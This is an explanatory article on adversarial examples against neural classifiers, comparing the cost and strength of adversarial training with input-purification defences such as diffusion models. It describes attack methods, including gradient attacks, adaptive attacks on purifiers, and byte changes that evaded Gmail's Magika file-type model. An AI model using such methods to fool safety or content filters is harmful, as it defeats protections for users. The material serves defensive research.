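# The cost of adversarial training across many classifiers and attack types, and defences that need no retraining

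## Adversarial examples, threat models and the two places to put a defence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to fit labelled data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In 2013, two research groups independently showed how to find such inputs for neural networks, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Defenders have since taken two approaches. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself by training it on attacked inputs. A plug-and-play defence leaves the trained classifier's weights unchanged and adds a component, usually one that processes each input before the classifier receives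 it.

The choice matters most to an organisation that runs many classifiers and cannot predict how people will attack them. Google is a good example. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail handles attachments. A quick scan checks for known malware, then a small neural network called Magika identifies the file type and routes the file to a scanner for that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. The researchers made Magika mislabel 90% of files by changing 13 bytes, chosen so that the file still worked. They then altered a malicious PDF this way, removed its file extension and sent it through Gmail to their own account.

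Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. A defender who had prepared only for computed pixel changes would have been unprepared for most of these attacks.

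### What the attacker may change

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may change the input in any way, since that attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For malware, the only goal of much interest is to have a malicious program labelled harmless.

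Threat models usually express an attacker's capabilities as a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly puts an image x in class c, an adversarial example is any valid image z that it puts in a different class and that satisfies d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d is the distance and ε is the budget.

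A lot hangs on the distance. Three are common for images. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, the l2 distance is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and the l1 distance is the sum of their absolute sizes. Here they are for a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255:

| Image | Pixel values | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120, 60, 200, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
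| Every pixel moved by 8 | 128, 52, 208, 11 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| One pixel moved by 16 | 136, 60, 200, 3 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The two altered images are equally far from the original in l2. In l∞ the single-pixel change is twice as large, and in l1 it is half as large. (The Gmail study counted changed bytes, a fourth measure called l0.)

The most common budget in this field is 8/255 in l∞. Software usually rescales brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, so 8 steps become about 0.031. A pixel at 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a pixel at 3 anything from 0 to 11, because brightness cannot go below zero. Every pixel can change at once, and on a colour image the limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values.

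A change that is within budget under one measure can exceed the budget under another. CIFAR-10, the field's usual test set, consists of small colour photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, and its customary l2 budget is 0.5. Moving every value by 8/255, the full l∞ budget, gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, well over 0.5. Conversely, an attacker who uses the whole l2 budget on one value can move it by 127/255, about sixteen times what the l∞ budget permits. Robustness under one of these threat models therefore does not imply robustness under the other.

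Budgets also have an upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Small budgets, however, leave out much of what real attackers do. Cropping an image, for example, changes many pixels by large amounts, yet a person still recognises the subject. Carlini and colleagues accept that small budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum because a classifier that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

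### One step of a gradient attack

The budget allows far too many images for an attacker to try them all, so the standard method is to search with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

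The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. Mądry and colleagues write the l∞ version as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed one. Take the four-pixel image again, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, and suppose the attack is already under way. The gradients here are invented for illustration.

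| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 60 | 200 | 3 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 52 to 68 | 192 to 208 | 0 to 11 |
| Current image | 127 | 55 | 205 | 1 |
| Gradient | +0.40 | −0.03 | −0.25 | −0.90 |
| After a step of 2 | 129 | 53 | 203 | −1 |
| After projection | 128 | 53 | 203 | 0 |

Pixel 1 exceeded the limit on its change and pixel 4 fell below the value for black, so the projection corrected both. Pixel 2 moved as far as the others despite its tiny gradient, because the formula uses only the gradient's sign. This makes sense under l∞, which limits each pixel's change separately, so there is no benefit in changing a pixel by less than its limit.

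Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 during training and 20 steps in their hardest test. Adversarial training runs an attack like this on every batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to bring the loss back down. This is why the defence is strong and also why it takes so much computation.

### What the attacker knows

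Computing that gradient requires the model's weights. A white-box attacker has them and knows everything else about the system. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs, but can still estimate gradients from many queries, or build an attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. The distinction hardly mattered at Gmail at first, because Google had published Magika with the same weights it used in production.

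"Grey-box" describes threat models between white-box and black-box, but people use the term loosely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises the loose use of all these labels. For plug-and-play defences, the useful definition is from *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020), in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence in front of it. An adaptive attacker also knows about the defence and designs the attack against the whole system.

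Accuracy can be much lower when attackers know about the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested input treatments that take little compute on 60 pages of the kind that AI agents read. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% (uncertainty range 28.3 to 51.7) against attackers who did not know about the compression and 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) against attackers who did. The sample is small, but the ranges do not overlap.

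Carlini and colleagues think a defender should assume that the attacker knows the method, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The defender may also keep secret any random numbers drawn afresh for each input, which matters for the many input defences that add noise.

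### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack, and it depends heavily on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure, and testing with a weak attack overstates it.

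Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make it harder to overestimate a defence's robustness. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores, so it can succeed where a defence has made the gradients useless. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

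A varied set of attacks is needed because a defence can withstand one attack and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 defence in the AutoAttack tests kept 89.48% accuracy against one of the two PGD versions and 0.00% against the other. Another scored 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% against the four attacks individually, and 18.50% against all four together, because different attacks succeeded on different images. For 48 of 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, and for 13 of those models the gap was more than 10 percentage points.

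AutoAttack has since become a common test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's clean accuracy beside its accuracy under AutoAttack; one entry from 2019 has 89.69% and 59.53%. But AutoAttack's four attacks are fixed, so they cannot be tailored to defences developed later, and Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimum test. This limitation matters most for plug-and-play defences. If a tester runs AutoAttack on the bare classifier and then passes the resulting images through the added component, the result is a grey-box figure, however strong the attacks are. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong attack designed for the specific defence.

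### Changing the weights or changing the input

A classifier f with weights θ gives the answer f_θ(x) to an input x. Adversarial training replaces θ with new weights θ′, so the answer becomes f_θ′(x). An input defence first applies a function g to the input, so the answer becomes f_θ(g(x)). The function g can be simple compression or a diffusion model, a generative network that adds noise to the image and then removes it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sorts defences by whether they change the model's training, its internal structure, or neither, but either change leaves the owner with a different classifier to test and deploy.

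People who favour input defences often praise them for three separate properties together: the classifier needs no retraining, the defence works with any classifier, and it is attack-agnostic, meaning that its developers used no examples of the attacks it is meant to stop. A defence can have one of these properties without the others.

Gmail's eventual fix changes the classifier's input but can't be added to an existing model. Nasr and colleagues scrambled the bytes that Magika receives, using a secret key and one round of AES encryption. They needed no attack examples to build the defence, and even an attacker with large resources but no key had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. A network trained on ordinary bytes cannot classify scrambled ones, so Google had to deploy a model trained with that key. Replacing a leaked key would presumably require training another model, which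 makes it hard to meet the requirement that a secret be easy to replace.

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, used an input-cleaning network that left the classifiers' weights unchanged but was itself trained on PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network failed to protect a classifier that had not been part of its training.

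| Defence | No retraining of the classifier | Works with any classifier | Attack-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | No | No |
| Gmail's keyed scrambling | No | No | Yes |
| Autoencoder of Vaishnavi and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | No |
| JPEG compression | Yes | Yes, for images | Yes |

Adversarial training has a "no" in the middle column because each run produces robust weights for only one network, even though the method applies to almost any neural network. The three properties describe a defence's convenience and breadth and are not evidence of its strength. JPEG compression is the only defence here with all three, and it fell to 8.3% once attackers knew about it.

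*Trans-defense* (2025) describes the input defence that advocates hope for: one fast enough for real-time use, robust to any type of attack, and able to protect any model without retraining. It says no existing defence met all three requirements. Whether one could, and whether adversarial training is the better choice in the meantime, depends on the answers to four questions.

A company that uses adversarial training to protect twenty classifiers must pay for it twenty times, and again whenever it replaces a model. A defensive component that really worked with any classifier would only have to be built once. How much that saves depends on how steeply the cost of robust training rises and whether the work done for one classifier can be reused for the next.

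When Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on Magika, attacks almost always succeeded if they changed more bytes than the attacks used in training. Training against larger changes reduced clean accuracy from 99% to 97% with 10 bytes, and to below 90% with 15. A defence built without attack examples has no such training limit, but it does not necessarily stop more attacks.

Adversarial training has a better record than input defences under adaptive attack. Croce and Hein called it one of the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. Input defences have repeatedly looked strong until someone attacked the whole system, and researchers now disagree about whether the newer purifiers are different.

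Adversarial training does not increase the time a classifier takes per input if its size stays the same, whereas a defence that adds a component takes extra time on every input. Gmail's scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. A diffusion purifier takes far longer because it has to run a large generative network on each image, often many times. It may also blur details that the classifier needs, even on images that nobody has attacked.

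## The case for adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce. Mądry and colleagues write this goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and δ the attacker's change. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as all those of at most 8/255 per pixel value, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's.

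This objective is appealing because it covers every allowed change, including changes that no existing attack would make. If the loss stays low even at the worst δ, no attack within the budget can succeed. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD instead and assumes it gets close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The team conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also resist any other gradient-based attack.

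The training loop has six steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run K steps of PGD on each image, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
6. Take the next batch and attack it from scratch, because the weights have changed.

Step 5 treats the attacked images as ordinary training data. This needs justification because changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that the method works for smooth functions if the attack finds the true maximum. Neural networks aren't smooth and PGD may not find the true maximum, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

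The network also has to be large enough, because the boundary between two classes has to go around a whole box of images near each training image. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some that could learn the ordinary task ended up giving every image the same label.

### What one update costs

Step 3 accounts for most of the extra computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual estimate. The forward and backward pass of each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so K attack steps plus the update itself take about K + 1 times as much as standard training, or about 11 times for the common 10-step attack.

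Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) get a factor of 9 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by counting FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. A full backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for the weights and for the values that flow between layers. An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes only about as much computation as one forward pass. The table gives both counts, in units of one forward pass.

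| | Full pass for each attack step | Count by Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attack steps | 30 | 20 |
| Output on the clean image, for the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the loss | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 27 |
| Multiple of a standard update, which costs 3 | 11 | 9 |

The second column is for the TRADES loss, which takes extra work because it uses the network's output on both the clean and the attacked image. With the plain loss, the same counting method gives 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times standard training.

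Shafahi and colleagues report that training a CIFAR-10 network took 5,418 minutes with a 7-step attack and 780 minutes with standard training. The ratio, 6.9, falls between the estimates of 8 from counting full passes and 5.7 from counting FLOPs. All three ratios are for a single update. Robust training also benefits from larger networks and much more data, which increase the total training time further.

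### TRADES and the loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy example to show why this can be unavoidable. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between two classes every ε along the line. A classifier that has learned this pattern perfectly makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. But an attacker who can move a number by ε can always push it into a neighbouring stretch, so under attack the classifier gets every input wrong. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

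Zhang and colleagues divide the errors under attack into two groups: inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie too close to the boundary between classes. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on an attacked version, x′, and is low when the two agree, whether or not they are correct. The attack used in training therefore looks for the image whose output differs most from the clean one. The weight 1/λ sets how much agreement matters. These are the results for a small CIFAR-10 network against 20 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.031:

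| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the TRADES weight rises, each extra point of robust accuracy means giving up more clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gains 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy, whereas raising it from 2 to 5 gains 2.4 points and loses 3.5. The owner can at least choose the balance, which is one reason TRADES has lasted. Bartoldson and colleagues were still using it in 2024.

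### The record under attack

Proponents of adversarial training first point out that the robustness is in the network's weights, so there is no separate component for an attacker to bypass or for the owner to run on each image. Robust networks tend to be large, which makes them slower per image, but they are smaller than they used to be. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 79 million parameters, while an earlier record holder reached 70.69% with 267 million.

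Adversarial training has also held up against attacks that came later. Zhang and colleagues list five other CIFAR-10 defences whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% once researchers attacked them properly. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy for their network, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, which came out three years later. TRADES fell a little further, from 56.61% to 53.08%.

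Training on strong attacks has lasted as a defence, but its record doesn't extend to every method that changes the weights. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 that trained networks in other ways are near the bottom of the same leaderboard, with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies of 0% to 1.35%.

Another reason to trust the figures is that an adversarially trained network normally has usable gradients and gives the same output for the same input, so standard attacks work on it as intended. When such an attack fails, the network is most likely robust on that image.

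### RobustBench's rules and ranking

The leaderboard's organisers made these properties a condition of entry. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, for example because they round their inputs to a few levels, since a gradient attack then has no gradient to follow. It also excludes classifiers with random steps, which make gradients noisy and can give the same image different labels on different runs, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input, because computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation. In the organisers' view, such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust, and each needs its own specially designed attack.

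These rules exclude diffusion purifiers that add random noise to each image, so the absence of these purifiers from the leaderboard does not show that they are weak. Adversarial training dominates the leaderboard partly because of these exclusions. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

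In April 2026, a network published in 2024 led the CIFAR-10 ranking for the 8/255 budget. The table shows how the results have improved.

| Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best entry of 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best entry of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
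| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has almost disappeared, with the leader only about a point below the standard network. That result took a very large network, about 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ FLOPs. Pan and Yao (2026) warn in *FastAT Benchmark* that so much generated data may blur the distinction between training and test images and so inflate the scores.

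The 73.71% robust accuracy may also understate how close the network is to human performance. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. From their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

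RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained. This has mattered most for entries that add a component to an already robust network. One such component, MeanSparse, appeared to raise the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, until an attack adapted to it lowered the figure to 73.10%. A second MeanSparse entry, built on a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under the adapted attack. A third entry added a block based on differential equations to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy, and its score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. None of the three has shown a gain over the network it started from. These components sit inside the network and don't treat its inputs, but their results are a reason to be cautious about any add-on tested only against standard attacks.

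### Free adversarial training

The obvious way to reduce the computation in adversarial training is to use less of it on the attack. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that updates the weights can also supply the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. Their "free" method uses each backward pass both to adjust the weights and to take one attack step. Because one step makes a weak attack, the method trains on the same batch m times in a row, and the attack grows stronger with each repeat. It makes only 1/m as many passes through the data, so the total number of updates is the same as in standard training.

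With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes instead of 5,418. Robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD was 46.82%, slightly above the 45.84% of the network trained with a 7-step attack, but clean accuracy fell from 87.25% to 85.96%. With the same method, robust training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, took two days on a single workstation with four graphics processors, whereas earlier projects had used 53 and 128 processors.

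Free training has done less well under stronger tests. On RobustBench, its robust accuracy is 41.47%, against 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method with the same network design. Pan and Yao's 2026 comparison gives every method the same network and training schedule and allows no extra data. In that comparison, free training is well behind the best methods on all three datasets.

### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

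A more direct way to reduce computation is to set K to 1. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in a single step, so training takes roughly twice as much computation as standard training. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter noted that free training still took more than 10 hours on CIFAR-10, and proposed taking one step from a random starting point instead. Their network is smaller than that of Mądry and colleagues, and its robust accuracy on RobustBench, 43.21%, is less than a percentage point lower.

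Single-step training can fail without warning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records an FGSM run in which accuracy against 10 steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. The training figures did not reveal this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, because the network still resisted the single-step attack. In a repeat with more frequent measurements, the fall took only 75 batches, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% as robustness disappeared. Even a 3-step attack was misleading, since accuracy against it rose to 86%.

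Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the failure to FGSM's fixed step size. FGSM always tests the network at the same distance from the original image, so the network can learn to lower the loss at that distance and nowhere else. One collapsed network they examined, trained at 8/255, withstood a single step of 6/255, but a step of 2/255 often fooled it.

To prevent collapse, SORA varies the step size at random. It also compares the image's gradient before and after each step, and takes smaller steps when the two point in different directions. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the comparison adds almost no computation, and in one run it gave a warning about 50 batches before accuracy began to fall. SORA prevented collapse across the tested datasets and network designs without changing its settings. This is valuable to anyone with many classifiers, because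 retuning a fast method for each one would soon cancel the computation it saves.

Many training programs keep a running average of the weights alongside the current ones. Pan found that this average stayed at 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. The collapsed weights had lost about three quarters of that robustness, but their training loss differed from that of the averaged weights by at most 7.5%, so Pan's explanation is that training had almost no signal to pull the weights back. Pan's method therefore checks accuracy against PGD on held-out images after each pass through the data, and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has dropped by more than 8 points.

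This is the best of the fast methods so far. The table compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. All figures come from Pan and from Pan and Yao. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder tests, with 100 and 200 classes.

| Method | Training time, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 117 min | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
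| Free training | 33 min | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| Plain FGSM | 33 min | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with a random start | 32 min | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| LIET, 2025 | 43 min | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method, 2026 | 63 min | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

(Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best on held-out images, which comes from before any collapse.)

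Pan's method matches multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on the other two datasets, in about half the time. LIET, which limits how much information about the correct label leaks into the attack, is 2.7 times as fast as multi-step training and loses half a point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It loses more clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100, where it scores 50.47% against 57.62% for multi-step training. GradAlign, an older safeguard that penalises disagreement between nearby gradients, took longer than multi-step training on Tiny-ImageNet.

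Pan helped to write the benchmark and both of the leading methods, so an independent replication would be useful, although the code is public. Pan's method never collapsed in four CIFAR-10 runs, but Pan notes that this is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Without the reset, half the runs collapsed. In one run of the underlying method, robustness vanished on the test images while held-out robustness stayed high, so the reset would not have triggered. The settings also don't transfer to CIFAR-100, where the strength of one loss term that works on CIFAR-10 cuts robust accuracy to 11.2%. Anyone using a fast method should run a full multi-step test on the finished network before relying on it.

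All these comparisons also use small networks and no extra data, and their best results are around 50% on CIFAR-10. The leading model, which reached 73.71%, was trained with a 10-step attack on every image. It is still unknown whether a single-step method could get near that figure with the same network and data.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

Someone who already has a good classifier can start adversarial training from its weights instead of random ones. Each update still takes as much compute as before, so any saving has to come from needing fewer updates, unless the updates are also changed to use less compute.

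In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training of text classifiers built on large language models, such as content filters. They started from latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations because searching over possible words is slow. Even with this method, 8 attack steps take about two thirds of the computation. They froze the model and trained a small added module with 0.0118% as many parameters. They also generated the attacks on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the neurons in certain layers.

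Together these changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. That reduction is small for a method that trains about one parameter in 8,500, because the attack still has to run forwards and backwards through most of the model.

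## The case for purifying inputs in front of an unchanged classifier

Unlike adversarial training, which needs a constant supply of attacked images, purification needs none. It assumes that ordinary photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and that an attack usually pushes a photograph slightly outside that fraction. A generative model trained on ordinary photographs can learn what they look like. If the model can turn any incoming image back into an ordinary one, the attacker's change should disappear, and the classifier should receive the kind of image it learned to classify.

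This argument doesn't depend on a particular attack or classifier. The main point of *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is that a purifier trained independently of both can protect existing classifiers against attacks that nobody foresaw. The classifier's owner might not even have to train the purifier. Nie and colleagues did no training and used public diffusion models that other people had built to generate images. As those models improve, purifiers that use them can improve too.

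The argument assumes that the generative model can separate the attacker's changes from the small details that distinguish one class from another. It also assumes that an attacker who knows about the purifier cannot find an image that still fools the classifier after purification.

### From Defense-GAN to diffusion

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, made the argument in almost its present form. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G learns to turn a short list of random numbers, z, into a realistic image. For each incoming image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises

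‖G(z) − x‖²,

taking 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. It then gives the classifier G(z) in place of x. The classifier only ever receives images that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on clean images should be bad at producing an attacker's pattern.

The first results looked excellent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM cut one classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%, and the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack cut it to 14.1%. With Defense-GAN, accuracy was 98.8% under FGSM and 98.9% under Carlini-Wagner. The same network trained on FGSM examples reached 65.1% against FGSM but only 7.7% against Carlini-Wagner. Purification should avoid this kind of failure, where a defence trained on one attack does not protect against another.

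On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Defense-GAN kept 87.9% accuracy against an FGSM attacker with full access to the classifier and the defence. It kept only 47.9% to 58.6% against attackers with no access, who built the same attack on a substitute network. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, because they could also run the substitute attack. The defence's 200-step search probably made the gradients useless to the better-informed attacker, in which case the 87.9% overstates the protection. Samangouei and colleagues had listed the difficulty of gradient attacks as one of the method's advantages.

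They also found that more search steps improved accuracy on clean images, but past a certain point the generator began to reproduce the attack as well. They warned that the settings might be hard to choose without knowing the attack. Diffusion purifiers have a similar problem.

*DiffAttack* (2023) summarises how other researchers kept the idea but changed the generative model. PixelDefend used a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Energy-based purifiers score how ordinary an image looks and move it step by step towards a better score. Nie and colleagues blamed the weak results of earlier purifiers on the generative models, because GANs tend to miss part of the variety in real images and energy-based models produce low-quality images. Their method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) notes that Blau and colleagues developed a very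 similar idea at the same time, and that others have since applied DiffPure's approach to tissue images, three-dimensional data and audio.

Nie and colleagues compared purifiers using BPDA, an attack that runs the purifier as normal but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 9.00% with PixelDefend, 54.90% with an energy-based purifier, 70.01% with a later score-based one and 81.40% with DiffPure.

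### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, developers add a known amount of random noise to clean images and train a network to estimate that noise. Once the network can do this at every noise level, it can turn pure noise into a new image by removing a little noise at a time. A purifier adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image, then runs the same removal process from that noise level instead of from pure noise.

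The first half is a single calculation for each pixel value:

x(t) = √a · x + √(1−a) · e.

Here x is the incoming value and e is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number a depends on the time t. It is 1 at t = 0, where there is no noise, and close to 0 at t = 1, where almost nothing of the image remains.

For l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops adding noise at t = 0.1. On a standard noise schedule, in which the variance added per step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, a is then about 0.897, so √a is about 0.947 and √(1−a) is about 0.321. As an example, an attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 120 to 128, and the random draw is 0.5. Diffusion models usually rescale brightness to run from −1 to 1.

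| | Unaltered pixel | Attacked pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0 to 255 | 120 | 128 |
| Rescaled, −1 to 1 | −0.059 | 0.004 |
| Multiplied by 0.947 | −0.056 | 0.004 |
| With noise of 0.321 × 0.5 added | 0.105 | 0.164 |
| Back on the 0 to 255 scale | 141 | 148 |

The gap between the two pixels is still a little under 8 levels, but the noise has a standard deviation of about 41, so nobody could tell from this one pixel whether an attacker had changed it.

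The second half, the reverse denoising, repeats one update many times:

x(t−1) = (1/√(1−β)) · ( x(t) − (β/√(1−a)) · ê ) + σ · z,

where t now counts the steps of the schedule. The network supplies ê, its estimate of the noise in each pixel, and β is the variance that the schedule adds at that step. In this example, the first update removes about 2% of the estimated noise. The last term adds a smaller amount of fresh random noise, with z a new draw and σ its size. DiffPure solves a continuous version of this equation in 100 small steps for t = 0.1, then passes the result to the classifier.

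The attack is removed if the network's noise estimate includes it. In the example the true draw was 0.5, but an unaltered pixel of 120 with a draw of 0.685 would have given the same noisy value, 0.164. If the network estimates 0.685, the implied clean value is (0.164 − 0.321 × 0.685)/0.947, or about −0.059, which is a brightness of 120. The network can make such an estimate from the surrounding pixels, which indicate what an ordinary picture would have in that place.

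The noise hides the attack's effect on any one pixel, but not its effect on the whole image. An attack that uses its full budget moves all 3,072 values in a coordinated pattern, and the shift along that pattern is still about ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The noise makes the attack ambiguous, and the denoising network has to remove what remains of it.

### Too little noise and too much

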